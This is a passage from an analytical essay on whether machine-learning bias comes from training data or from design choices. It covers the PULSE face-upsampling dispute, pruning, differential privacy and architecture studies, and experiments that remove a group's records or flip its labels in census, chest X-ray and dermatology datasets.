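The program uses StyleGAN, a face generator from the chip company Nvidia that turns a list of numbers, z, into a picture of a face, G(z). PULSE starts with a random list, generates the face, shrinks it to the size of the input, and measures the mismatch:

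mismatch = | shrink(G(z)) − input |

It then adjusts z to reduce the mismatch and repeats this 100 times, which takes about five seconds. Some lists produce pictures that are not faces, so the search stays close to the kind of list StyleGAN was trained on. The calculation never compares the result with the real person. The tool's creators told Vice that it "makes high-resolution faces of imaginary people".

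The generator's training data affects which matches are easy to find. Menon and colleagues cite an analysis of StyleGAN's output in which 72.6% of the faces were white and 10.1% were Black. Suppose a blurred picture matches 3 in 1,000 of the generator's Black faces but only 1 in 1,000 of its white ones. Among 100,000 generated faces, there would be about 73 white matches and 30 Black ones. A program that picked one of these matches at random would return a white face about 71% of the time, even though each Black face is three times as likely to match the picture.

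The search method also matters. With the same 103 matches, a program that always returned the most common kind of face would return a white face every time. A program that displayed ten of the matches would at least show the user how ambiguous the picture was.

El Mahdi El Mhamdi, one of LeCun's critics on Twitter, also argued that the loss function matters. He said that a system trained on the whole American population would make nearly everyone look white if it minimised squared error, while more people might look Black if it minimised absolute error. He was right that the loss matters but probably had the two losses the wrong way round. The average minimises squared error and the median minimises absolute error. If 70% of the faces that fit a blurred photograph have a skin brightness of 0.8 and 30% have 0.3, the average is 0.65 but the median is 0.8, the majority's value.

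Menon and colleagues added a section on bias to their paper after the episode and tested several explanations. They varied the search region and tried many random starting points, but neither seemed to have an effect. They also checked whether PULSE failed to find a match more often for some groups, using 100 photographs per group. It succeeded for 79.2% of Black faces, 83.4% of white faces and at least 87% of faces in every other group. White faces had the second-lowest success rate, so failed searches do not explain why PULSE produced so many white faces. The team concluded that the bias came mostly from StyleGAN.

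Mario Klingemann, an artist who works with AI, told The Verge that he had used the same generator and the same blurred photo of Obama with a different search method, and had found more non-white faces simply by starting from different random points. Neither he nor the Duke team gives counts, so the disagreement is hard to interpret, but his pictures show that the generator could produce non-white faces that fit the blurred photo.

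LeCun was probably right that the training data was the main cause in this case. His prediction about Senegal is plausible, but it changes only the data, so it cannot show that the design has no effect. StyleGAN may have added to the imbalance. Menon and colleagues note that generators like it do not necessarily reproduce the full variety of their training photographs, and that this may make dataset bias worse. Comparing the 72.6% with the share of white faces in the training set could test this.

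Deborah Raji, co-author of the second audit of gender classifiers, was more concerned that nobody had tested the tool on people of colour before its release. She told The Verge that this negligence was "astounding". Her criticism applies whichever part of the system caused the result.

### Hooker's argument about design

*Moving beyond “algorithmic bias is a data problem”* (Hooker, 2021) responds to the general belief behind LeCun's first tweet. Sara Hooker, then at Google Brain, argues that a model does more than reflect the bias in its dataset, because design choices raise or lower the harm that the same data does.

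She first notes that a dataset's makers can repair it only if they know in advance which attributes matter and have complete labels for those attributes and for every proxy, meaning a feature that reveals group membership. They rarely have that knowledge or those labels for large collections of images or text. Most training sets therefore remain lopsided, with a few common kinds of example and many rare ones, and designers have to decide how to build models from them.

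The usual loss functions measure average error, which depends little on rare examples. If an engineer also wants the model to be small or to protect people's privacy, the model has to sacrifice something, and losing accuracy on rare examples raises the average error least. Hooker compares this to building a house with a fixed number of bricks, where a bigger living room leaves fewer for the other rooms. The length of training can also matter. Networks tend to learn rare and difficult examples late, so stopping early affects those examples most.

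Hooker wants people to keep paying attention to the data, but she thinks changing a model's design is often easier than collecting comprehensive labels. She also thinks that blaming biased data lets people who build models treat bias as somebody else's problem. *Bias in the Machine?*, a later philosophical paper, draws on her account of why data repairs fail but questions whether any technical mitigation can achieve fairness on its own.

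One weakness in the argument is that to know whether a change helped a particular group, a designer still needs labels for that group, at least in the test data. But a test set is much smaller than a training set, so this requirement is easier to meet than the one she objects to.

### Pruning

Pruning a network means deleting many of its weights, the numbers set by training. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) trained networks to classify celebrities in photographs as blond or not blond. They pruned between 30% and 99% of the weights, and trained 30 networks at each level to distinguish the effect of pruning from chance. Blond women appeared in 14% of the training photographs and blond men in 0.85%.

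Pruning 95% of the weights reduced average accuracy only from 94.7% to 93.4%. The errors changed much more than that suggests. The pruned figures here follow from the percentage increases that Hooker and colleagues report:

| | Men, unpruned | Men, 95% pruned | Women, unpruned | Women, 95% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 0.93% | 1.39% | 4.12% | 4.38% |
| False negative rate | 62.7% | 67.9% | 19.1% | 26.8% |
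| Overall error rate | 2.4% | 3.0% | 7.2% | 8.9% |

Hooker and colleagues emphasise the first row, where the rate rose by 50% for men and by 6% for women. They connect this to the scarcity of blond men and say that compression "cannibalizes performance on low-frequency attributes" to preserve the average.

The table supports that conclusion less well than claimed. A false positive here is a man wrongly labeled blond, and men who are not blond are common in the data. Errors about blond men are false negatives. Pruning raised the false negative rate by 5 percentage points for blond men and by 8 for blond women, who are far more numerous. The unpruned network already failed to identify nearly two-thirds of blond men, so most of the harm to them came before the pruning. The experiment shows that a nearly constant average can hide uneven changes, but which sex lost more depends on the error measure.

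The individual photographs provide better evidence for the claim about rare cases. Removing 90% of the weights changed the most common label among the 30 networks for 3,229 images, and attributes that were rare in the training data were overrepresented among these. The unpruned networks were also less accurate on these images. Hooker and colleagues suggest that auditors look at such images first, since finding them requires no labels for sex, age or anything else.

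A later paper, *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023), found that networks can lose up to 90% of their weights without added bias if engineers choose which weights to remove across the whole network and then train it further. Bias emerged at higher levels of pruning. This weakens the case against pruning itself, but it fits Hooker's broader argument because the effect on bias depends on how engineers prune.

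### Private training

A model can leak information about the people in its training data. Differential privacy limits this by guaranteeing that adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a tiny allowance for failure. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. At ε = 5, a common setting in experiments, the factor is about 148.

Training normally computes a gradient for each example, which shows how to adjust the model to reduce the loss on that example. The usual private training method shortens every gradient that exceeds a fixed length, to limit each person's influence, and then adds random noise to the total.

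Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, found that training with differential privacy reduces accuracy more for groups that are rare in the training data. They trained a gender classifier on 29,500 lighter-skinned faces and 500 darker-skinned ones, and differential privacy reduced its accuracy more on the darker-skinned faces. They found the same pattern in classifying the sentiment of tweets, using 60,000 in standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English. They use "disparate impact" to mean an uneven loss of accuracy, not the legal doctrine.

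To find out why, they used handwritten digits and cut the number of 8s in the training set from 5,851 to 500:

| Accuracy | Digit 2, about 6,000 images | Digit 8, 500 images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 99% | 97% |
| Private training | 98% | 77% |

A network fits rare examples badly at first, so their gradients are long. Early in ordinary training, the average gradient had a length of 12 for the 8s and less than 3 for the common digits. A limit of 1 cuts a gradient of length 12 to a twelfth of its length, but cuts one of length 3 only to a third. Training also has few chances to make up for this, since a random batch of 256 images contains only two or three 8s. Either shortening the gradients or adding noise alone left accuracy on the 8s at 93%. Doing both reduced it to 77%, apparently because the shortened gradients were too weak to overcome the noise.

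Group size was not the only factor. In a dataset of plants and animals, the private model did well on reptiles even though they were relatively scarce. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) cites later studies in which private training widened gaps between groups of equal size, and one in which the larger group lost more because its data was more complex and produced longer gradients.

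In their own experiments on six datasets, privacy widened the accuracy gap in four when they reused the settings that worked best for ordinary training. The result depended on the error measure. On census income data, for example, the gap between men and women widened in plain accuracy but not in AUC, which measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones.

Demelius and colleagues found only partial support for another team's 2023 suggestion that the problem mostly disappears if engineers choose settings, such as the learning rate, specifically for private training. Tuning this way raised overall accuracy on every dataset, but it narrowed the accuracy gap on three and removed privacy's effect on the gap on just one, a set of COMPAS records. They still recommend it because settings borrowed from ordinary training gave erratic results, though every extra round of tuning can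 leak some private information.

### Architecture and loss function

LeCun's claim that one standard network is no more biased than another is fairly easy to test. In *Rethinking Bias Mitigation* (2022), Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues trained 29 architectures on two sets of celebrity photographs, CelebA and VGGFace2. They completed 355 training runs with various loss functions and training settings. They had already balanced both sets by gender, applying the remedy that LeCun proposed.

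The task was to find another picture of the same person. For each photograph, the researchers counted how many pictures of other people the network placed closer to it than the nearest other picture of the same person. If the average count was 2 for women and 0.5 for men, the disparity was 1.5.

Disparity varied considerably between architectures, and accuracy predicted it poorly. Among the reasonably accurate models, the correlation between error and disparity was 0.11 on CelebA and 0.29 on VGGFace2. An engineer who picks the most accurate network may therefore miss one that is nearly as accurate and has much less disparity. The team then ran an automated search over 729 variants of one good architecture. On CelebA, the search produced three networks with error rates of 3% to 4%, all with lower error and lower disparity than any standard network with an error rate under 10%.

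Dooley and colleagues go too far in concluding that biases are "inherent to neural network architectures themselves". Equal numbers of men and women do not equalise hairstyles, make-up or photo quality, so the data could still have contributed to every gap they measured. Some of the variation was also random. When they retrained the best models three times, the results for a few standard architectures differed widely between runs. The experiment does establish that changing the architecture can substantially change the gap, even with the same photographs.

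They also cite an earlier finding that untrained face recognition networks, whose weights are random, show much the same bias as trained ones. Training data cannot have caused the bias in the untrained networks, but the test photographs could have, if pictures of the same woman vary more than pictures of the same man.

Despite its title, *Exploring Disparity-Accuracy Trade-offs in Face Recognition Systems* (Jaiswal, Basu and colleagues, 2025) examines gender classification. The researchers built ten models from three existing systems, trained or adjusted all of them on a single dataset, and combined them with four loss functions and seven test sets, for 266 configurations. In the smallest system, a routine design change, adding shortcuts that carry information past some of the network's layers, made it more accurate for women and less accurate for men, even though the training photographs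 stayed the same.

Two of their results are more favourable to LeCun. The more complex systems had a smaller gap between men and women, and the loss function affected that gap less, which suggests that some design choices matter less as models improve. But the three systems also differed in what they had learned before the experiment, so complexity may not be the reason. The test data also mattered a great deal. On three gender-balanced sets of photographs of well-known people, the same model favoured men on some and women on others, so comparing two architectures on one benchmark could easily get the direction of the bias wrong.

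### Whether the data is still to blame

The best defense of the data explanation is that most of these effects occur only when the data are imbalanced. Private training reduced accuracy on the 8s because there were only 500 of them. With 5,851, the model would presumably have classified them about as accurately as the 2s. On this view, the design only worsens a problem that the data created.

The digit results support the first half of this reply but not the second. Scarcity lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points under ordinary training and 21 under private training. Private training lowered it by 1 point for the common digit and 20 for the rare one, the 8. (The comparison is slightly unfair to the 8s, which the researchers picked because they are easily confused with other digits.) Most of the loss occurs only when scarcity and private training are combined, so it can't sensibly be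 divided between them. Either collecting more 8s or giving up the privacy guarantee would remove nearly all of the gap.

The choice of repair then depends on how difficult each one is. Another 5,000 handwritten digits are easy to collect, but records of a rare disease may not exist in larger numbers, and patients may have agreed to share theirs only because of the privacy guarantee. In that case, better settings for private training or a weaker guarantee would be more useful.

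The reply is weaker where the groups are equal in size. Dooley and colleagues balanced their photographs by gender and still found large differences between architectures, and private training can widen gaps between equal groups. A defender can answer that one group's data was more complex, which is also a fact about data. That may well be true, but complexity depends on the model, because a pattern that a small network cannot represent may be simple for a larger one. Demelius and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the private algorithm and concluded that it could not be separated from the properties of the data.

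### Where a bias is and who is responsible for it

Part of the 2020 dispute was about blame. Charles Isbell, a computer scientist, objected to LeCun's framing because it "moves responsibility away from the designer of an algorithm". Catherine Stinson, a philosopher at Queen's University in Canada, begins *Fuck the Algorithm* (2022) with the dispute. Stinson argues that people on both sides conflated where in a system a bias is located with who, if anyone, is responsible for it.

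Suppose LeCun was right that PULSE's bias came from the generator's training photographs. The Duke researchers did not take those photographs, but they chose the generator and released the tool without checking how it treated people who were not white. Raji could therefore hold them responsible without disputing LeCun's account of the cause. Conversely, a flaw in the search method would not by itself show that they had been careless.

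Stinson lists five places where bias can arise: the choice of problem, data collection, algorithm design, model building and use. By an algorithm she means a set of rules for a particular task, which is more than bare mathematics but less than a whole computer system and the people around it. Many people mock the idea of a biased algorithm because they are thinking of bare mathematics.

In one of her examples, school boards in the Toronto area assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order in 2020, and then could not hire enough teachers. Children whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two extra weeks for lessons. The list of names was complete and accurate, so correcting the data could not have fixed the problem. The same rule does no harm when it sorts people into queues at a conference.

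Stinson's example of bias in model building is the British school exams of 2020. After the pandemic cancelled the exams, officials used a model to adjust teachers' grades. The model relied so heavily on each school's past results that a pupil could not receive an A*, the top grade, if nobody at the school had earned one before. Grades at private schools rose on average, while those at state schools in poor areas fell. Stinson says the training data was not the problem, because it included every school's results. A defender of the data explanation could reply that those results recorded existing inequality, which is pre-existing bias. But the records were accurate about the schools, and the unfairness came from a rule that applied a school's history to individual pupils.

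Stinson's clearest technical example, k-means clustering, is less decisive than it looks. K-means is a standard method that sorts points into a chosen number of clusters, k, to minimise the squared distances between the points and the centres of their clusters. Stinson describes a large, spread-out group and a small one some distance away. With two clusters, both centres end up in the large group, and every member of the small group is far from a centre. Researchers fixed this by changing the objective, but in some cases adding data also works. Suppose 50 people stand at 0 on a line, 50 at 10, and a separate group of 5 at 20. The best two centres are at 0 and about 10.9, so the group of 5 is far from both. If that group had 100 members, the best centres would be at 5 and 20, and the group would have its own. Where a bias is located can therefore be as hard to settle as what caused it, because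 changing either the data or the objective would sometimes remove it.

In *Is algorithmic bias a data problem?* (2026), Kino Zhao questions the more basic assumption that models are biased because they preserve the bias in their training data. Zhao points out that philosophers who study data largely reject the idea that data has essential features that survive every analysis. Yet people who write about algorithms often assume that social bias passes easily from records to predictions, even when engineers try to remove it. If most features of data can be lost in analysis, it is odd that social bias should be so durable.

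The tension Zhao describes does not refute the data explanation, since label bias can persist through training. But how much persists depends partly on whether the model can distinguish the groups, so the designers' choice of features can make predictions based on the same unfair records more or less biased.

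## Removing one group from the training data in tabular and medical models

Outside face recognition, researchers have also varied a group's share of the training data. They remove some or all of that group's records from a medical or tabular dataset, train a model on the rest, and test it on all groups.

### Sex balance in chest X-rays

Some of the best evidence for the data explanation comes from chest X-rays. In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) trained networks to detect 14 diseases in a public collection of 112,120 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They varied the share of training images that came from women, using 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. The male and female images included equal numbers of cases of each disease, so differences in how common the diseases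 are could not explain the results. They repeated the experiment with 20 random divisions of the data and measured AUC, which is how well a network ranks patients with a disease above those without it.

Networks trained only on men were worse at diagnosing women than networks trained only on women, and the same was true with the sexes swapped. Even when a sex made up 25% of the training set, its average AUC was significantly lower than when the set had equal numbers of men and women. The pattern held for three network designs and for CheXpert, a second collection of 224,316 X-rays.

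Models trained on a balanced set performed about as well on each sex as models trained only on that sex. Replacing half of the women's images with men's therefore did not measurably worsen performance on women, but replacing three-quarters did. The paper shows the losses in charts and significance tests but gives no AUC values in its text. A later experiment on the same collection, described below, gives an idea of their size. With no women in the training set, a network found 39% of women's recorded diseases instead of 44%.

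Larrazabal and colleagues wanted regulators to explicitly recommend sex balance. They noted that the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on certifying diagnostic software did not list sex among the variables for describing patients.

### Re-examining the X-ray gap

The NIH collection has up to 184 X-rays per patient, and software extracted the diagnoses from written reports. If a report read "no change from previous", the software could record "no finding" even when the previous X-ray had shown a disease. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (2023) with one X-ray per patient, choosing one with a recorded disease where possible. Their training sets were 0%, 50% or 100% female.

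Changing the share of women in the training data changed accuracy for some diseases, in a few cases strongly. If imbalance were the only cause of the gap, networks would be more accurate for whichever sex was in the majority, but this did not happen for most combinations of disease and collection. For pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, networks were more accurate for men in the NIH collection even when the training set was entirely female. For the same disease in CheXpert, they were more accurate for women.

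One proposed explanation for the gap was that breast tissue leaves the lungs underexposed. Weng and colleagues removed the breasts by cropping out the lower two-fifths of every image, and the gap remained. They also trained pneumothorax networks on one collection and tested them on the other. Large gaps between men and women appeared only in tests on NIH images, whichever collection the network was trained on. This suggests that the cause lies in the NIH test images or their labels, which a different mix of training images would not change.

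Label errors are one possible cause of unequal accuracy. Accuracy rose considerably when the researchers favored X-rays with a recorded disease over randomly chosen ones, which suggests that many of the "no finding" labels are wrong, especially in the NIH collection. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) concludes that label noise is probably not a major cause, because eight radiologists who read the X-rays of 500 CheXpert patients disagreed at similar rates across groups. This is weak evidence against label bias. Radiologists who all tend to miss the same disease in women would still agree with one another, and most of the labels that networks learn from were produced by software, not by this panel.

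Studies that don't change the training data can't show whether its makeup causes unequal accuracy. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that a network did better on men in every dataset tested, and worse on the younger and older patients who were scarce in its training data. The scarcity may have caused those errors, but disease in the very old may also be harder to see on X-rays.

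### Eight tests of a missing group

Marina Ceccon and colleagues made a broader comparison in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), partly with the data rules of the EU's AI Act in mind. They used seven datasets and eight combinations of dataset and protected attribute:

- Adult: census records, with high income as the outcome, compared by sex and again by marital status
- COMPAS: defendants, with no rearrest as the outcome, compared by race
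- Crime: American communities, with a low rate of violent crime as the outcome, compared by race
- Folktables: newer census records, with employment as the outcome, compared by race
- German: loan applicants, with good credit as the outcome, compared by age (over 25, or 25 and under)
- NIH: the chest X-rays, with disease as the outcome, compared by sex
- Fitzpatrick17k: photographs of skin conditions, with a tumour as the outcome, compared by skin type (the two darkest types against the other four)

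For each pair, the researchers damaged the training data by measured amounts. The underrepresentation factor, u, is the share of the disadvantaged group that they deleted, so u = 0.8 leaves a fifth of the group and u = 1 leaves nobody. The flip factor, f, is the share of the group's positive labels that they changed to negative. They also measured the strength of proxies (features that reveal group membership) by training a second model to predict each person's group from the other features. Its AUC, which they call sAUC, is 0.5 if the features reveal nothing about group membership and 1 if they separate the groups perfectly. The main models never received the protected attribute, and the researchers left the test data unchanged.

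The table shows the true positive rate of the advantaged group minus that of the disadvantaged group, averaged over ten runs. The models trained on the two image collections were neural networks. The others were logistic regression models, which add up weighted features.

| | Full data | 80% of group removed | Whole group removed | 20% of positives flipped | All positives flipped | Proxy strength (sAUC) |
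|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.935 |
| Adult, marital status | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.989 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.694 |
| Crime, race | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.985 |
| Folktables, race | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.682 |
| German, age | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.794 |
| NIH, sex | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.998 |
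| Fitzpatrick17k, skin type | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.895 |

Removing 80% of the disadvantaged group changed no gap by more than 0.03, and none of these changes was statistically significant. Removing the whole group significantly widened two gaps, those between men and women in Adult and in the X-rays. Ceccon and colleagues concluded that the literature overemphasises underrepresentation in training data.

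In the Adult dataset, the gap barely changed until the last fifth of the women were removed. A likely reason, untested in the paper, is that the records include whether a person is a husband or a wife. Married people in this dataset are far more likely than others to earn over $50,000 (44.5% against 6.7%). A model trained only on men can learn how being a husband relates to income, but it has no examples of wives. A small number of women would supply those examples, and adding more would help little. This fits the nearly flat learning curve that Rolf and colleagues found for women in census income data.

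For marital status, removing unmarried people from the training data narrowed the gap. Few unmarried people have high incomes, so a model trained on their data seldom predicts a high income for them. With a random forest, which combines many decision trees, removing them raised their true positive rate, the share of high earners correctly identified, from 35% to 51%. The study's other measures imply that the share of other unmarried people wrongly predicted to have high incomes also rose by about four percentage points, which the true positive rate doesn't measure.

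### Wrong labels and strong proxies

Flipping labels generally widened the gaps more than removing data did. With 20% of women's positive labels flipped, the Adult model identified 40% of high-earning women instead of 53%, while the rate for men stayed at 61%. In the X-rays, the same amount of flipping widened the gap in true positive rates from 0.01 to 0.09, although about half of the increase came from a higher rate for men.

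The damage was greatest where there were strong proxies for group membership. A model can fit errors in one group's labels only if it can distinguish that group from the other. With weak proxies, it has to learn a compromise between the two groups' labels, which partly protects the mislabelled group but can harm the other.

The compromise harmed both groups badly in COMPAS. When Ceccon and colleagues flipped every positive label for Black defendants, the share of non-rearrested Black defendants that the model classified correctly fell from 68% to 7%. The rate for white defendants fell from 85% to 22%, although their labels were unchanged. The gap between the groups narrowed slightly, from 17 to 15 percentage points, so an auditor who looked only at the gap would have missed the damage. The proxies in Folktables are equally weak, but the flipped labels did less harm to both groups because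 the disadvantaged group is only 11% of the data.

The researchers tested the role of proxies directly by deleting, one at a time, the features that best predicted the protected attribute. As sAUC fell, the same number of flipped labels widened the gap less. Deleting the strongest proxy for marital status from Adult greatly reduced the gap, while deleting the strongest proxy for race from Folktables had little effect.

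Sex can't be removed from an X-ray by deleting a column, as it can from a table, because signs of it can appear throughout the image. In *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023) tested eleven combinations of medical image collection and protected attribute. A network could predict a patient's sex from a photograph of the back of the eye with an AUC of only 0.64, but from a chest X-ray with an AUC of at least 0.98. They then mislabelled 25% of one group's positive cases as negative. Accuracy fell significantly only in combinations where the AUC for predicting the group was above 0.9. Networks trained on the mislabelled data stored more information about group membership when the images contained more of it, while networks trained on the original labels showed no such relationship.

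Stanley and colleagues found a similar pattern in mammograms, but the effect of mislabelling depended on the labels used to set the threshold. Mislabelling a group that the network could not distinguish barely changed any group's true positive rate when the researchers set the threshold with correct labels. When they used equally faulty labels, the rate fell by nearly 0.10 for every group.

### Leaving a group out instead of adding it with bad labels

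In six of the table's eight pairs, the gap was larger when 20% of the group's positive labels were flipped than when the group was left out of the training data, and in the other two the gaps were equal. The clearest case is again marital status, where the logistic regression identified 22% of high-earning unmarried people when trained with their partly mislabeled records and 37% when trained without their records.

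Ceccon and colleagues conclude that adding disadvantaged people to a training set without checking their labels can do them more harm than good. The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests. In every pair except marital status, the difference between the two options was no larger than the variation between runs, and omitting the unmarried helped them even when all the labels were correct. The paper's direct comparison also lists COMPAS and NIH as exceptions, which is hard to reconcile with the separate gap figures in the table.

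The study also proposes a warning sign of label bias that can be checked without correct labels. The sign is that the model ranks positives above negatives less reliably when the positives come from the disadvantaged group. This measure rose in nearly every dataset as the researchers flipped more labels, though it barely rose in COMPAS. They admit that corrupted records may be impossible to distinguish from accurate records of groups that really differ.

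### How far the conclusion goes

Deleting 80% of a group and flipping 20% of its positive labels are not comparable amounts of damage, because deletion removes information that the other group may also supply, while flipping adds false information. Most of the datasets are also fairly large. Even after 80% of the women in Adult are deleted, well over a thousand remain, so the experiments provide little evidence about a group with only 50 members.

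Most of the models are also simple. Logistic regression gives each feature a single weight for everybody, so more data about women can only adjust weights that also apply to men. The random forest was more sensitive. When it was trained only on men, the share of high-earning women it correctly identified fell from 54% to 34%, and the gap grew from 0.10 to 0.30. But removing 80% of the women widened the gap only to 0.12. The neural networks, the most flexible models in the study, also changed little, so simplicity can't be the whole explanation.

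For skin photographs, the result depended on the error measure. Removing everyone with very dark skin had no significant effect on the true positive rate comparison. But it significantly changed balanced accuracy, which averages the true positive and true negative rates: the network went from one point better on dark skin to three points worse. Removing only a fifth of those images had the same effect, so the cause may be something other than the number of dark-skinned patients.

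Another possibility is that the groups in these datasets mostly share the same patterns. Education may predict income in much the same way for men and women, in which case a model can learn about either group from the other's data. *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness* (2024) varied group shares in Adult, Crime and a set of law-school records while keeping the size of the training set fixed. It suggests that when changing the groups' shares does not change a gap, the outcome may be harder to learn for one group.

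The most serious limitation is the test data. Ceccon and colleagues call their test sets "unbiased", by which they mean random samples of the original datasets with the original labels. COMPAS records arrests, not crimes, and software extracted the X-ray diagnoses. In Fitzpatrick17k, two dermatologists checked 504 images and found that 3.4% had the wrong label and only 69% clearly showed the disease named, according to *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets* (2024). If the labels miss many of a group's positive cases, a better model can score worse on the test. The experiments also cannot show the effect of adding new members of the group with better labels than the existing ones. Jones and colleagues likewise warn that their own supposedly clean data may already contain errors, though they expect these to be smaller than the ones they introduced.

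Even so, adding more records of a group does not always help that group. The researchers urge people not to use the results as an excuse to neglect inclusion. They recommend that developers with few reliable records of a disadvantaged group use them first to test the model.

### Sex and age in skin-lesion images

Skin images give the data explanation more support. In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) trained networks to distinguish malignant from benign lesions, using training sets with seven ratios of men to women, from all male to all female. Each set had about 3,500 images, split evenly between malignant and benign lesions and between patients below and above 60. The test set had equal numbers of men and women.

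Underrepresentation harmed women more than men. The basic network was more accurate for men when men made up 75%, 95% or 100% of its training images, but about equally accurate for both sexes when women made up 50%, 75% or 95%. It was more accurate for women only when all the images were of women, and that gap was smaller than the one favoring men in the all-male set. The researchers suspect this is because networks rely on visual cues specific to men.

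A commercial skin-cancer network that Sies and colleagues tested in 2022 was also trained mostly on images of men, but it showed no significant gap between the sexes. It had more than 150,000 training images. Raumanns and colleagues think the size of the dataset explains the difference. This is plausible because 5% of 3,500 images is 175 images of women, while even a quarter of 150,000 would be 37,500. Their own evidence is limited because they repeated each test with only five random divisions of the data and ran no significance tests. The gaps between men and women were also smaller on two outside collections, one of smartphone photographs from Brazil and one of images from Italy.

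Their results for age count against underrepresentation as the explanation for unequal accuracy. They trained networks on sets weighted towards younger patients, older patients or neither, and accuracy was always highest for patients aged 50 or under. This was true even for the set weighted towards older patients, whose 2,348 images included about 820 of people over 80 and about 120 of people aged 50 or under. The researchers suggest that wrinkles and changes in pigment and blood vessels make lesions harder to recognise on older skin. In Chen, Johansson and Sontag's terms, that would be noise, which more images of the same kind cannot remove.

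### Dark skin in dermatology

A 2025 systematic review, *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, pooled earlier results and found that AUC was 0.07 lower for darker skin. The review treats this gap as support for the view that imbalanced training data is a major problem, but the gap alone does not show what caused it.

Experiments with Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), a dataset with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses and many images of both light and dark skin, are more informative. *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (2021) reports that existing diagnostic models did worse on these images than on their original test sets, and that both dark skin and uncommon diseases contributed to the drop. One of the models had trained on images from the same sites, so unfamiliar cameras or clinics are less likely to explain its errors. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*,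 a 2026 review, reports that the performance gap between light and dark skin shrank after the study's team, led by Roxana Daneshjou, trained models further on DDI images.

This is good evidence that the right data can help, but it doesn't isolate the effect of skin colour, because the new images also included uncommon diseases and had more reliable labels. Daneshjou's team found that dermatologists, who label many of the usual training images, are less accurate on dark skin. Patients with dark skin may therefore suffer from both underrepresentation and label bias, and biopsies help with the label bias.

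Researchers disagree about how much of the loss is due to skin colour. *Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (2026) reports only a small effect of skin tone on DDI and examines whether the mix of diseases matters more when models are applied to new patients. It cites a study of a remote dermatology service in which the mix of conditions, not demographics, drove the differences in error. If dark-skinned patients in a test set have more unusual diseases, adding pictures of common moles on dark skin to the training data would not help them much.

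Two smaller studies suggest that lesions look different enough on different skin for representation to matter. King (2025), in *The Impact of Skin Tone Label Granularity on the Performance and Fairness*, found that networks trained for one range of skin types generally classified lesions better than a single network trained on a balanced mixture. *Performance of Artificial Intelligence Imaging Models in Detecting Dermatological Manifestations* compared a model for lighter skin with one for darker skin, each trained on the same number of cancer images. The model for lighter skin still did better, so equal accuracy might require more images of dark skin than of light. The study had few images of darker skin, so its result is tentative.

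Overall accuracy can hide such differences. *Predictive Representativity* (2025) used 165 images from Bogotá to test models trained on HAM10000, a popular collection of skin lesion images that includes little dark skin. Overall accuracy was about 72%, the same as on the original test images, but precision, the share of lesions classified as malignant that were malignant, differed noticeably between lighter and darker skin.

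### When a group's share matters

Larrazabal's and Ceccon's teams both found that leaving women out of the X-ray training data made networks significantly worse for women. They disagree mostly about how much this loss matters. It appears when a group is rare or absent, and it is small compared with the effect of badly corrupted labels.

A group's share matters most when the model needs to learn something from that group that the others cannot teach it. Alloula and colleagues proved a version of this for networks in which only the last layer is retrained. Take people with the same true label, and let ε be the largest difference between two groups in the probability of any set of internal representations. If two networks learn from different mixes of the groups, then for either group

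change in the group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

If ε is 0.02 and overall accuracy changes by one percentage point, the group's accuracy can change by at most five points. The theorem gives only an upper limit, but in practice the effect of a group's share also tended to grow with the separation between the groups. The effect was up to ten times as large when the researchers trained whole networks as when they retrained only the last layer. It shrank when they forced a network to represent the groups more similarly.

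This condition is different from having strong proxies. A network can identify a patient's sex from a chest X-ray almost perfectly, but a disease may still look much the same in men and women, so the network can learn most of what it needs to diagnose women from images of men. If women's labels are wrong, however, a network that can identify women can learn a worse rule for them. Removing every woman from the NIH training data lowered the network's detection rate for women's recorded diseases from 44% to 39%. Flipping a fifth of women's positive labels lowered it to 40%, and flipping all of them lowered it to 3%.

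The number of examples that remain also matters. Removing 80% of a large group may leave enough examples, while 5% of a small skin-lesion dataset is too few. Adding examples of a group should narrow an accuracy gap when four conditions hold: the group has few examples in absolute terms, its cases differ from other people's in ways that matter to the task, its labels are about as accurate as everyone else's, and the images or records contain enough information to make the diagnosis. People with dark skin probably meet the first two conditions in many dermatology datasets. Whether they meet the third depends on who labelled the images and whether a biopsy confirmed the diagnosis.

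## The US health-care algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

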